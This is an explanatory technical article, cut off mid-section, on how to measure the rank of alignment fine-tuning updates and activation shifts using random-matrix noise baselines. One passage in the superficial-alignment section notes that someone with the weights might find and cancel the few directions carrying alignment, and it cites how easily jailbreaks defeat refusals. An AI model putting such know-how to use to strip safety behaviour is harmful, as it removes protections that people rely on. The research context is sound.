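# Measuring the effective dimensionality of alignment fine-tuning updates

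## What is the dimensionality of a fine-tuning update, and which number measures it?

The dimensionality of a fine-tuning update is the number of independent directions in which further training has moved a language model. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little more on a smaller, chosen set of data. Alignment fine-tuning is the kind that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Researchers call the change "low-rank" when a few directions account for most of it. That term covers several measurements, and two of them can differ by a factor of a hundred on the same matrix even when both are correct.

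A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most of that computation is matrix multiplication. Each layer has several weight matrices, grids of numbers learned in training, and each matrix multiplies a list of numbers computed earlier in the network. These intermediate values are called activations and, unlike the weights, they change with the prompt.

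In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then fine-tune the resulting base model, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they supply prompts with good answers and adjust the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model rewards them, and the update makes the rewarded answers more likely. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) examines each stage of OLMo 2, an open model fine-tuned with SFT, DPO and RL in that order. Developers use RL to teach mathematical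 reasoning as well as human values and safety rules (*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, 2025), so plenty of post-training has little to do with safety. The final model is called an aligned model. Its most studied safety behaviour is refusal, declining to help with a harmful request, partly because refusals are easy to recognise and count.

### The weight update and its singular values

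The weight update is a weight matrix's value after fine-tuning minus its value before, ΔW = W_after − W_before. It has the same shape as the original matrix, with one entry for each weight.

Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called the singular value σ. The piece multiplies an activation's component along the input direction by σ and outputs the result along the output direction. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. By convention, the strongest piece comes first. The rank of the matrix is the number of pieces whose strength is above zero.

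Suppose fine-tuning changes a tiny matrix by

| | |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 |

All four weights have changed, but the bottom row is half the top row, so the matrix has rank 1. It turns the input (1, 2) into (10, 5), which is five times as long, and turns the perpendicular input (2, −1) into (0, 0), so its only nonzero singular value is 5.

Changing the bottom-right entry from 2 to 2.1 doubles the rank to 2, although the matrix has barely changed. Its singular values are now about 5.04 and 0.04. *Sampling from large matrices*, a mathematical paper behind one of the measures below, makes the same point: small disturbances barely affect the norm of a matrix (its overall size) but can drastically change its rank. Real weight updates always contain such disturbances and, as Altaf notes, are full rank in the strict sense, so a useful count has to be less sensitive to small disturbances.

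Softer counts usually use energy, the sum of the squared singular values. It equals the sum of the squares of all the matrix's entries (4 + 16 + 1 + 4 = 25 in the first matrix above, which is 5²). A direction's share of the energy is pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …). *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (Balzano, Ding and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem that justifies this measure: keeping the k strongest pieces and discarding the rest gives the closest rank-k matrix to the original, with a squared error equal to the energy of the discarded pieces. If the ten strongest directions hold 90% of an update's energy, the best rank-10 approximation misses the other 10%.

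### Activation shifts and trainable budgets

Researchers also speak of dimension for two quantities that are not the rank of ΔW.

One way to measure an update's dimensionality is to run the base and aligned models on the same prompt and take the difference between their activations at the same layer, called the activation shift. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) stacks the shifts for n prompts into a matrix with d rows, where d is the length of an activation, and counts the directions needed to hold 95% of the matrix's energy. With 200 prompts and activations of 4,096 numbers, the count cannot exceed 200, whatever the training did. The result therefore depends on the choice of prompts, whereas the weight difference ΔW depends only on the two models.

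The activation shift compares two models on the same prompt. It is easy to confuse with the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Nakamura also uses. The refusal direction is the difference between one model's mean activation on harmful requests and its mean activation on harmless ones.

The remaining quantity is the smallest number of adjustable values needed to learn a behaviour. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) introduced it as the intrinsic dimension of a learning problem in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. Their toy example has 1,000 parameters. The first hundred must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 independent directions in which one can move from any solution without breaking them, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 − 990 = 10.

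Nobody can write down the full set of solutions for a real network, so Li and colleagues searched for it by experiment. They froze the D starting weights θ₀, drew a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and trained only a short list z of d numbers:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

They then raised d until the network reached 90% of the performance of ordinary training. A digit classifier with 199,210 weights reached this level at about d = 750. They chose 90% because the d needed to fully match ordinary training varied widely and was sometimes close to D.

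Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, have since formalized the procedure by defining intrinsic dimension as the smallest d at which a random d-dimensional plane meets the set of solutions with probability one. For flat solution sets, this gives the same subtraction as in the toy problem. For any bounded set of solutions, however, the strict definition gives the full number of parameters, even when the task is simple, because a random plane of any lower dimension can miss the set. Practical versions therefore need a tolerance, either on the probability of meeting the set or on how good a solution has to be. The 90% rule is the second kind. A plane may also contain a solution that the optimiser never finds, so a measured intrinsic dimension depends on the training method and the tolerance as well as the task.

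*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the experiment to language models by setting θ₀ to the pretrained weights. RoBERTa-Large, with about 355 million parameters, needed 322 trained numbers to reach 90% of its full score at judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. When the method also learned one scale factor per layer, it needed 207. A similar task with about a hundred times as many training examples took 774. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers, and the requirement fell as pretraining went on. These figures are upper bounds, since a well-chosen subspace might do better than a random one. The 90% threshold is also lenient. If full fine-tuning scores 85%, then 76.5% counts as a solution, on a yes-or-no question where guessing scores 50%.

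Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, grew out of these two results. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, hypothesized that if training a few numbers is enough, the weight update might have a low "intrinsic rank". Their method freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update, ΔW = BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. The developer chooses r in advance, and the rank of ΔW cannot exceed r. In GPT-3 the activations have 12,288 entries, so a square weight matrix holds about 151 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 1 trains 24,576.

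Very small ranks did well on WikiSQL, a task of turning questions into database queries. Updating two types of matrix in GPT-3 gave a score of 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Updating only one of the two types gave 68.8% at rank 1 and 70.5% at rank 4, so the rank needed depends on how many matrices may change. Hu and colleagues warn in a footnote that they do not expect a small rank to work for every task, and give the example of a task in a different language from the one used for pretraining.

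LoRA shows that a low-rank update can be enough, but it doesn't measure what unrestricted training does. The low rank of a LoRA update mostly reflects a setting the developer chose before training. The two methods also change the weight matrices differently. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* reports that LoRA adds new, strong singular directions, called intruder dimensions, and that full fine-tuning does not.

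### Why one dimension does not fix another

Training only a few parameters can produce an update of full rank. If d = 1 in the formula θ = θ₀ + Pz, training adjusts a single number, but that number multiplies a random column with an entry for every weight in the model. Every weight therefore changes, and the update to each weight matrix is a random matrix, which has full rank.

An update can also have low rank but many trained parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* that rank-1 LoRA on Llama3-8B still trains at least 3 million numbers, because every adapted matrix in every layer needs its own pair of vectors. Their smaller method, TinyLoRA, shares a few trained numbers across many matrices. Training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) with RL brought a 7.6-billion-parameter model to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.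 The size of the gain is less certain than the final score, because the paper gives the starting score as 76% in one place but lists the same untrained model at 88.2% in a comparison across several benchmarks.

The training method matters a good deal. On the same task, SFT reached 83% with 13 numbers and 84% with 120, while RL reached 95% with 120. Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because SFT has to fit every detail of a worked answer, including many that have nothing to do with being right, whereas the useful signal in RL is only the reward, which is at most one bit per sampled answer when answers are simply right or wrong. If so, a budget measured under RL does not apply to the same behaviour taught by demonstration.

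*Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when RL may change every weight, more than 70% of the weights stay the same, yet the update to each layer is nearly full-rank. A sparse matrix can have full rank, and a dense one can have low rank. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal has full rank, though only 1,000 of its million entries are nonzero, while a matrix of the same size with the same nonzero number in every entry has rank 1. The near-full rank is also consistent with the 13 trained numbers, because that budget is a minimum that suffices for the task, while the rank describes the update from one unrestricted run.

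The activation shift can have a lower dimensionality than the weight update because it also depends on the prompts. If a weight matrix receives the same activation x in the base and fine-tuned models, its output shifts by ΔW·x, where ΔW is the weight update. Over many prompts, the shifts are the columns of ΔW·X, where the columns of X are the activations. The rank of this product cannot exceed the rank of either ΔW or X, so even a full-rank update will produce a shift that looks one-dimensional if the prompts are nearly identical.

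A rank-1 update yields a one-dimensional shift only at the output of its own matrix. Balzano and colleagues likewise describe the influence of adapters on activations as low-rank before the network's nonlinear steps. After those steps, the shift can spread into more dimensions. For example, if two units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, adding (1, 1) to the incoming activations (3, −5) changes the output by (1, 0), while adding it to (−5, 3) changes the output by (0, 1). The same shift at the input therefore produces changes in two different directions at the output. A large model repeats this through dozens of layers, each with its own updates.

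Finally, Nakamura states that the rank of an activation shift gives no information about the depth of the computation that produces it. For example, a model could refuse by adding one fixed vector to its activations whenever a request is harmful. The shift would have a single direction, but deciding which requests are harmful could take most of the network.

### Five measures of rank

Altaf collects five soft counts that apply to any of these matrices. To compare them, suppose an update has 1,000 directions. The strongest holds 10% of the energy, and the other 999 share the remaining 90% equally. Each weak direction then holds about 0.09% of the energy, and its singular value is √(0.0009 / 0.1), or about 9.5% of the largest. The last column of the table gives the same measures for a second matrix with the same top direction but only 99 equal weak ones.

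| Measure | Formula | 1 strong, 999 weak | 1 strong, 99 weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count, cutoff 1% | number of σᵢ ≥ 0.01 σ₁ | 1,000 | 100 |
| Threshold count, cutoff 10% | number of σᵢ ≥ 0.1 σ₁ | 1 | 100 |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ), with qᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 985 | 98 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k with p₁ + … + p_k ≥ 0.9 | 889 | 89 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σpᵢ² | 92.5 | 55 |
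| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ₁² = 1 / p₁ | 10 | 10 |

The threshold count is the crudest measure. In the first matrix, each weak direction is just under a tenth as strong as the top one, so raising the cutoff from 1% to 10% lowers the count from 1,000 to 1. The second matrix has a tenth as many directions, but its weak directions are about 30% as strong as the top one, so its count at the 10% cutoff is a hundred times higher. Counts for real updates are less sensitive to the cutoff, but in one of Altaf's own fine-tunes the same change still lowered the count from 97% of the maximum to 79%.

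*The Effective Rank* (2007) proposed the entropy effective rank in signal processing as a real-valued extension of rank, because whole-number ranks are awkward to minimise. It treats the singular values as probabilities and measures how evenly they are spread. Because it uses σ rather than σ², it reduces the difference between strong and weak directions, so the one strong direction barely lowers the count.

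The most practical measure is the energy rank, the smallest number of directions that together hold at least 90% of the energy. In the first matrix, the top direction holds 10% and reaching 90% takes another 888 weak directions, so the energy rank is 889. The 90% threshold is again a choice, and published figures use both 90% and 95%.

The participation ratio squares the energy shares before adding them, so large shares dominate. In the first matrix, the top direction contributes 0.01 to the sum and the other 999 together contribute 0.0008. Stable rank emphasizes large shares most, because it depends only on the top one. *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, a neuroscience paper, explains stable rank as a sum in which each direction contributes its energy divided by that of the strongest direction. Each contribution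 is between 0 and 1, so directions as strong as the top one count fully and faint ones add almost nothing. The drawback appears in the last row, where a top share of 10% gives a stable rank of 10 whether 99 or 999 other directions follow.

According to Del Giudice (2020), an effective dimensionality of n means that the structure is equivalent to n perpendicular dimensions with equal variance. A matrix with exactly ten equal directions scores 10 on every measure in the table except the 90% energy rank, which gives 9. The other measures differ from one another only when the directions are unequal, because each uses a different formula to convert unequal variances into an equivalent number of equal dimensions.

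Three of the five rates lie on a single scale. Altaf writes them as Rényi ranks, after a family of entropies:

R_α = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α))

The order α sets how heavily R_α weights the large shares. At α = 0 every nonzero share counts as 1, which gives the ordinary rank; the threshold count is the same count with a cutoff. At α = 2 the formula becomes 1 / Σpᵢ², the participation ratio. As α grows, the largest share dominates and the formula tends to 1 / p₁, the stable rank. For any matrix, R_α never increases with α, so a stable rank below the participation ratio is not a finding about a particular update.

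The entropy effective rank and the energy rank do not belong to this family. The energy rank is a cutoff on a running total. The entropy effective rank resembles order 1, where the Rényi formula tends to the exponential of the Shannon entropy, but order 1 uses the energy shares p, while the entropy effective rank uses the singular values. On the first matrix, the order-1 value is 693 and the entropy effective rank is 985. Personality researchers use the order-1 version, computed from the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix, which are already squared quantities. *Quantifying spectral information and redundancy in high-dimensional personality taxonomies* favors it over the order-2 measure because it gives the smaller components more weight.

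The names for these measures are inconsistent. *Sampling from large matrices* uses "numerical rank" for what is now called the stable rank, while later work on RL updates uses the same term for a threshold count. The neuroscience paper uses "effective dimension" for the stable rank, and Nakamura's "effective rank" is a 95% energy rank. A claim such as "the update has an effective rank of 12" is meaningless without the formula used, and still not very informative without the value that formula gives for a random matrix of the same shape.

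### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Interest in how much alignment changes a model owes much to the superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model which of the formats it already knows to use with people. To test this, Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 chosen examples, with no preference training or RL. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons.

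The evidence on safety was thinner. Thirteen of the 1,000 training examples showed the model partly or fully declining a toxic or malicious request. After training, the model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely. It answered only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent safely, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. This is a large effect for thirteen examples, but the model was still far from refusing dependably.

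The hypothesis includes no claim about rank, and the experiment does not imply that the update has low rank. In training, each token contributes one rank-1 term to the gradient of a weight matrix (the error signal times the incoming activation). A thousand examples totaling about 750,000 tokens supply far more terms than a matrix with several thousand rows has directions. The idea that a few examples change the weights in only a few directions is an additional assumption, though a natural one.

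*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that earlier studies of the superficial alignment hypothesis showed only that superficial methods can achieve some degree of alignment, not how superficial ordinary alignment is. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of the dispute over the hypothesis to undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Supporters have variously cited how few examples adaptation needs, how few parameters it has to change, and how well a good prompt works without training. Critics have replied that performance on many tasks keeps rising through a great deal of post-training.

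Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose replacing all of these measures with one, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. The program may contain training data, a small adapter or a prompt, and its length in bits counts everything except standard software libraries. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any working program sets an upper limit. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not refusal, and on some of these tasks they found programs of 151 kilobytes or less that brought models of 3 to 32 billion parameters to strong scores. Getting the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained typically took megabytes to gigabytes, but far shorter programs reached the same level after post-training. On this account, post-training shortens the program needed to reach abilities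 the model already had. Program length is related to the trainable budget, and is no closer than the budget to the rank of ΔW.

If alignment depends on only a few directions in the weights, someone with access to the weights might find those directions and cancel them, and a developer might protect them while training the model on something else. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* starts from the first concern, citing how easily jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) defeat alignment. Both uses assume that the directions in which the update is largest are also the most important for the behaviour. Singular value decomposition ranks directions only by size, so testing that assumption requires an experiment on the model's behaviour.

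## What does pure noise look like, and when does a real direction stand out from it?

A rank measure should be compared with a baseline, its value on a matrix with no structure. Random-matrix theory, the study of large matrices filled with random numbers, gives this baseline in a few short formulas. It also gives the minimum strength at which a real direction stands out from the noise.

The noise in a weight update is the part that behaves like independent random numbers and favours no direction. It is not measurement error, because subtracting one set of weights from another is exact. In an activation shift, noise is the variation from prompt to prompt that favours no direction.

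### The Marchenko–Pastur law

A pure noise matrix X has d rows, n columns, and independent random entries with mean zero and variance σ². Each column is one sample, such as the activation shift on one prompt, and each row is one dimension. The sample covariance matrix is S = XXᵀ/n. Its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of X divided by n, and each is the average squared size of the samples along one direction.

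The true variance is σ² in every direction, so one might expect every eigenvalue to be close to σ². That happens only when there are far more samples than dimensions. Marchenko and Pastur showed in 1967 that as d and n grow with a fixed aspect ratio γ = d/n, the eigenvalues spread over the range

σ²(1 − √γ)² to σ²(1 + √γ)²

with a density at λ of √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πγσ²λ), where λ₋ and λ₊ are the two ends. This range is the bulk, and its upper end is the bulk edge. If there are more dimensions than samples, d − n of the eigenvalues are zero and the remaining n fill the same range.

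Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, simulate noise with 500 dimensions and 1,000 samples. The true variance is 1 in every direction, but the Marchenko–Pastur law predicts sample eigenvalues spread from 0.09 to 2.91. They point out that someone who saw only these eigenvalues might conclude that the data had low-dimensional structure.

Pure noise has a strongest direction because singular value decomposition finds the unit vectors u and v that maximize uᵀXv. The top singular value is that maximum. If we choose u and v before looking at X, uᵀXv is a random number with standard deviation σ. If we fix only v, the best u points along Xv, which has d random entries, and uᵀXv rises to about σ√d. If we fix only u, the best v raises it to about σ√n. Choosing both together gives about σ(√d + √n), and squaring this and dividing by n gives the bulk edge.

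The stable rank of noise follows directly. An m-by-n matrix of noise has energy mnσ², and its strongest direction has energy σ²(√m + √n)², so

stable rank = mn / (√m + √n)²

The stable rank of a square noise matrix is a quarter of its full rank. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of pure noise has a stable rank of 1,024, even though none of its directions stands out. Its participation ratio, given by mn/(m + n) for an m-by-n matrix, is 2,048. A noise matrix with 4,096 dimensions and 200 samples has a stable rank of 134.

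### One real direction

Now suppose the samples vary more along one direction than along the others. Johnstone's spiked covariance model describes this with the true covariance

Σ = σ²(I + θvvᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix and v is a unit vector. The variance is σ²(1 + θ) along v and σ² in every perpendicular direction, so the strength θ is the extra variance along v as a multiple of the noise variance. The real direction v is called a spike.

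In large matrices, the spike separates from the bulk only if θ is greater than √γ. Above that threshold, the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance and the squared cosine between its direction and v tend to

top eigenvalue = σ²(1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ)

squared cosine = (1 − γ/θ²) / (1 + γ/θ)

At or below the threshold, the top eigenvalue stays at the bulk edge and the squared cosine is zero. The strongest direction in the data then carries no information about v.

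In the simulations by Bandeira and colleagues, γ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.71. For a spike of strength 1.5, the formula predicts an eigenvalue of 3.33, and the simulation produced one clearly above the bulk. With a spike of strength 0.5, the eigenvalues looked the same as those of pure noise.

The threshold follows from a short argument that Bandeira and colleagues give for σ = 1. Let Z be the sample covariance of pure noise. The spiked sample covariance has the same eigenvalues as Z(I + θvvᵀ), and rearranging the eigenvector equation shows that any eigenvalue λ outside the bulk must satisfy

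vᵀ(λI − Z)⁻¹Zv = 1/θ

Since v has no special relation to the noise, about 1/d of its squared length lies along each eigenvector of Z. The left side is therefore close to the average of λᵢ/(λ − λᵢ) over the noise eigenvalues λᵢ. This average shrinks as λ rises above the bulk edge, so it is largest at the edge, where it equals 1/√γ. When θ is below √γ, the right side is larger than this maximum, so the equation has no solution above the bulk. When θ is above √γ, solving for λ gives the formula for the top eigenvalue.

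Mathematicians call this change the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who proved it for complex Gaussian data in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (2005) and conjectured the same threshold for real data. In *The Spectral Geometry of Misalignment*, Gupta (2026) credits the limit for real data to Paul and to Baik and Silverstein's *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*. With several spikes, each one above the threshold produces its own eigenvalue above the edge (*Central limit theorems for eigenvalues in a spiked population model*, 2008).

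*The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices* (Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi, 2011) proves the matching result for a fixed low-rank matrix added to noise, which is the form needed for weight updates. Its formula for the squared cosine reduces to the one above, as does the Johnstone and Lu version that *A Guide for Sparse PCA* quotes. The July 2026 preprint of the textbook by Bandeira and colleagues has γ/θ² in the denominator instead of γ/θ, which appears to be a misprint.

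### The Tracy–Widom test

These formulas are limits for infinitely large matrices. In a finite matrix of noise, the top eigenvalue varies around the bulk edge and may land slightly above it by chance. The Tracy–Widom law describes this variation after the eigenvalue is centred and scaled by values that depend only on σ² and the shape of the matrix. Baik and colleagues note that the law also holds for a broad class of non-Gaussian noise.

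This gives a test with a known false-alarm rate. For 4,096 dimensions and 200 samples, Gupta's formulas give a centre of 30.5 and a scale of 0.17, in units of σ². The 95% point of the law for real-valued data is about 0.98, so pure noise exceeds 30.5 + 0.98 × 0.17, or about 30.7, in 5% of cases.

A spike just above the threshold will usually fail this test. In the same example, the threshold is 4.53. A spike of strength 5 is about 10% above that, but its eigenvalue is only 0.05 above the edge, well within the random variation. At strength 6 the gap is 0.36, just enough to pass. Near the threshold, the location formula makes the gap proportional to the square of the excess strength, not to the excess itself, as Gupta assumes. The smallest detectable excess therefore shrinks as n^(−1/3), more slowly than the n^(−2/3) that Gupta gives.

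### Activation shifts from 200 prompts

The table shows what happens to a spike of strength 10 when activations have 4,096 entries. The spike's true variance is 11 times the noise variance. Eigenvalues are in units of σ².

| | 200 prompts | 2,000 prompts | 20,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect ratio γ | 20.5 | 2.05 | 0.205 |
| Bulk edge | 30.5 | 5.9 | 2.1 |
| Threshold strength √γ | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.45 |
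| Eigenvalue of the spike | 33.5 | 13.3 | 11.2 |
| Squared cosine with the true direction | 0.26 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

With 200 prompts, the nonzero noise eigenvalues run from 12.4 to 30.5 times the true noise variance, and the upper end of that range is the bulk edge. They are this large because the noise has 4,096 units of variance in total but 200 samples can span only 200 directions, so each direction gets about 20.5 units on average. The spike's true variance of 11 is below the whole range, and its eigenvalue reaches 33.5 only because noise adds to it.

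The spike easily passes the Tracy–Widom test, but the estimated direction is poor. Its squared cosine with the true direction is 0.26, which corresponds to an angle of about 59 degrees. Removing the estimated direction from a model's activations would mostly remove noise, so a weak effect on behaviour would be little evidence that the true direction doesn't matter. With 20,000 prompts, the angle falls to about 8 degrees.

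The same 200 prompts give a much more reliable estimate of which prompts express the direction than of the direction itself. Each singular value has a direction among the activations and a matching pattern across the samples, and Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give a separate formula for the squared cosine between each of these and its estimate. Here the squared cosine for the pattern across prompts is 0.72. The pattern is easier to estimate because it has only 200 coefficients, while the direction has 4,096.

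A shift shared by all prompts can also produce a spike. Suppose every column is the same vector μ plus noise. The shared part is a rank-1 matrix, and its energy is n‖μ‖², as *Subject clustering by IF-PCA and several recent methods* notes for a similar matrix. It therefore acts as a spike of strength ‖μ‖²/σ², even though it doesn't vary between prompts.

In high dimensions, even a small average shift can produce a spike that stands out from the noise. If the average shift μ is 0.05σ in each of the 4,096 coordinates, where σ is the noise's standard deviation, the strength is 4,096 × 0.0025 = 10.24, more than twice the threshold for 200 prompts. A top direction in an uncentred matrix may therefore be only the average shift. Subtracting the average column from every column, called centring, removes this spike. The uncentred matrix is suited to testing whether alignment moves activations in a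 consistent direction, and the centred matrix to measuring in how many directions the shift varies between prompts.

### A square weight update

For weights, treat the update as noise plus a real rank-1 piece, ΔW = N + βabᵀ, where a and b are unit vectors and β is the piece's singular value. If N is m by n with entries of variance σ², the real piece has energy β² and the noise has energy mnσ². Its singular value stands out when

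β² / (mnσ²) > 1/√(mn)

In a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a real direction needs energy equal to 1/4,096 of the noise energy, or about 0.024%, to reach the threshold for standing out. Its singular value is then 64σ. This threshold is lower than the noise's top singular value of 128σ because noise adds to the direction's strength.

Recovering the direction accurately takes more energy than detecting it. For a square matrix, the squared cosine simplifies to 1 − 1/θ, where θ is the direction's energy divided by the threshold energy. The squared cosine is 0.5 at twice the threshold and 0.9 at ten times the threshold, where the direction's energy is still only 0.24% of the noise energy.

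Suppose the update has a hundred real directions, each just below the threshold. None of them produces a singular value separate from the noise, even though their combined energy is about 2.4% of the noise energy. If training had put all that energy into one direction, it would have had about a hundred times the energy needed to be visible.

If the noise level is right, the number of spikes is therefore a lower bound on the number of real directions. This is because adding a matrix of rank r to noise can push at most r singular values above the largest singular value of the noise, an exact inequality that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi use in their proof. The count can still be far too low, and even a count of zero is compatible with many weak real directions.

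The same transition occurs while a network learns. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple linear network whose weights start as random noise. Training shrinks the noise and strengthens the signal, and with a suitable step size the learned direction separates from the bulk. They write the threshold as √γ + γ, in units of the noise variance, because their signal strength includes the noise already along the learned direction.

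### When the noise is uneven

Everything so far assumes white noise, meaning noise that is independent and equally strong everywhere. Gupta argues that a benign update is plausibly close to white noise because it is smaller and less structured than the trained weights, but leaves this as an assumption. The assumption is harder to justify for activations because some coordinates vary far more than others.

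For other kinds of noise, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that the threshold depends on the full distribution of the noise's singular values. An n-by-n matrix of Gaussian noise with entries of variance 1/n has the same energy, n, as a random n-by-n rotation, but their thresholds differ. The Gaussian matrix has singular values from 0 to 2, and a real direction needs a singular value above 1 to stand out. The rotation's singular values all equal 1, so any added direction stands out. For example, adding a direction with a singular value of 0.1 raises the largest singular value from 1 to about 1.05.

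In practice, uneven noise is more likely to create false directions than to hide real ones. If some noise directions have several times the average variance, their eigenvalues can exceed a bulk edge calculated from the average. Those directions then look real, so the spike count is no longer a lower bound on the number of real directions.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Spectrum Is Not Enough*, found a large mismatch of this kind in the activations of small image classifiers. Across fifteen activation matrices, the second-largest eigenvalue was 5.3 to 73 times the edge calculated from the average of the bulk. On artificial data with white noise, the same calculation matched the expected edge to within 1%. Some of the excess could come from real structure in the images, which eigenvalues alone can't distinguish from uneven noise. Zhang and Wang conclude that the white-noise threshold has no calibrated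 meaning for these networks. The mismatch may be a different size in language models, which are far larger.

With white noise, the squared cosine rises smoothly from zero once a spike passes the threshold. Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues (2026), in *Discontinuous BBP transitions*, show that it instead jumps to a positive value if the density of noise eigenvalues falls off faster than linearly near the edge. This can happen when samples contribute unequal amounts of noise, as prompts might. In finite matrices of this type, a real direction can emerge well below the theoretical threshold in one dataset and stay hidden in another, so results from one set of prompts are a poor guide to results from a second.

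Analysts can estimate the noise level from the data or scramble the data to destroy its structure. Either way, they have to decide which features of the matrix count as noise.

### When there are many real directions

The formulas above also assume that the number of real directions stays fixed as the matrix grows. Forner, Maloney and Rosenow (2025), in *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers*, study the case where real directions make up a fixed fraction r̃ of all directions. Noise then spreads a group of equally strong real directions into a continuous band of eigenvalues. A gap appears only when the whole band lies above the noise eigenvalues, so these directions must be stronger than a single real direction would need to be to stand out.

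The extra strength needed grows as the cube root of r̃, so even a small fraction of real directions has a large effect. In a square matrix, a single direction needs a strength of 1. Under the exact formula from Forner and colleagues, the required strength rises to 1.59 when 1% of the directions are real and equally strong. For a hundred directions out of 4,096, it is 1.83, and at that strength they together hold about 4.5% as much energy as the noise.

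The same theory corrects the earlier example of a hundred directions just below the single-spike threshold. These directions don't form a separate group, but they push the upper edge of the spectrum from 4.0σ² to about 4.3σ². If the noise were perfectly white and its variance known, this shift would be about thirty times the Tracy–Widom scale. A test would then detect that the matrix was not pure noise, but not how many real directions it had. In a real update, slightly uneven noise could widen the bulk by the same amount.

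Real directions can also differ in strength. Forner and colleagues consider a signal that uses every direction, with squared singular values that follow a power law, so a few are large and progressively more are small. After they added noise, the upper part of the spectrum still followed the power law. Every direction in such a matrix contains some signal, so the number of eigenvalues above an assumed noise edge depends on the noise level and cannot be the number of real directions.

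## How can the number of real directions be estimated from one model or a few hundred prompts?

Every estimator of the number of real directions compares a matrix's singular values with those that noise would produce. The noise can come from a simulation, a scrambled copy of the data, a formula fitted to the middle of the spectrum, or a second measurement. All of these work for activation shifts because each column comes from a separate prompt, but a weight update is harder to analyze because there is only one.

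### Parallel analysis

John Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965. The analyst simulates many noise matrices with the same shape and per-coordinate variance as the data. The strongest direction in the data counts as real if it is stronger than the strongest simulated ones. The analyst then compares the second direction with the simulated second directions, and continues until one fails. Horn required a direction to exceed the simulated mean, while later users usually require it to exceed the 95th percentile.

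A popular version by Buja and Eyuboglu shuffles the data instead of simulating noise. For activation shifts, the analyst shuffles each coordinate's values across prompts, separately for every coordinate. This keeps the values but breaks the links between coordinates. If the data contain only noise, the real matrix's top singular value has a 5% chance of exceeding those of all the shuffled copies when there are 19 of them.

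*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (2017) cites a comparison of 20 methods in which parallel analysis and its variants did best. In *Deterministic parallel analysis*, Dobriban and Owen (2017) say the method succeeds because it selects directions whose singular values exceed the largest singular value of the noise. They also cite an older simulation study in which about 65% of parallel analysis's errors were overestimates.

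Shuffling doesn't change a coordinate's mean, so an average shift shared by all prompts remains in every shuffled copy. The method therefore suits the centred matrix and can miss a consistent shift in the uncentred one.

One very strong direction can also hide weaker ones, which Dobriban and Owen call shadowing. Shuffling destroys the direction but keeps its energy, which then counts as noise. If a direction spread over many coordinates holds half the energy, the shuffled copies have twice the true noise variance and twice the bulk edge. The remedy is to estimate the strong direction, subtract it and test again. Dobriban and Owen thought this still selected too many directions in genetic data, so they also raised the threshold for keeping one. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) lists sensitivity to large signals as a weakness of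 existing versions.

### Sign flips

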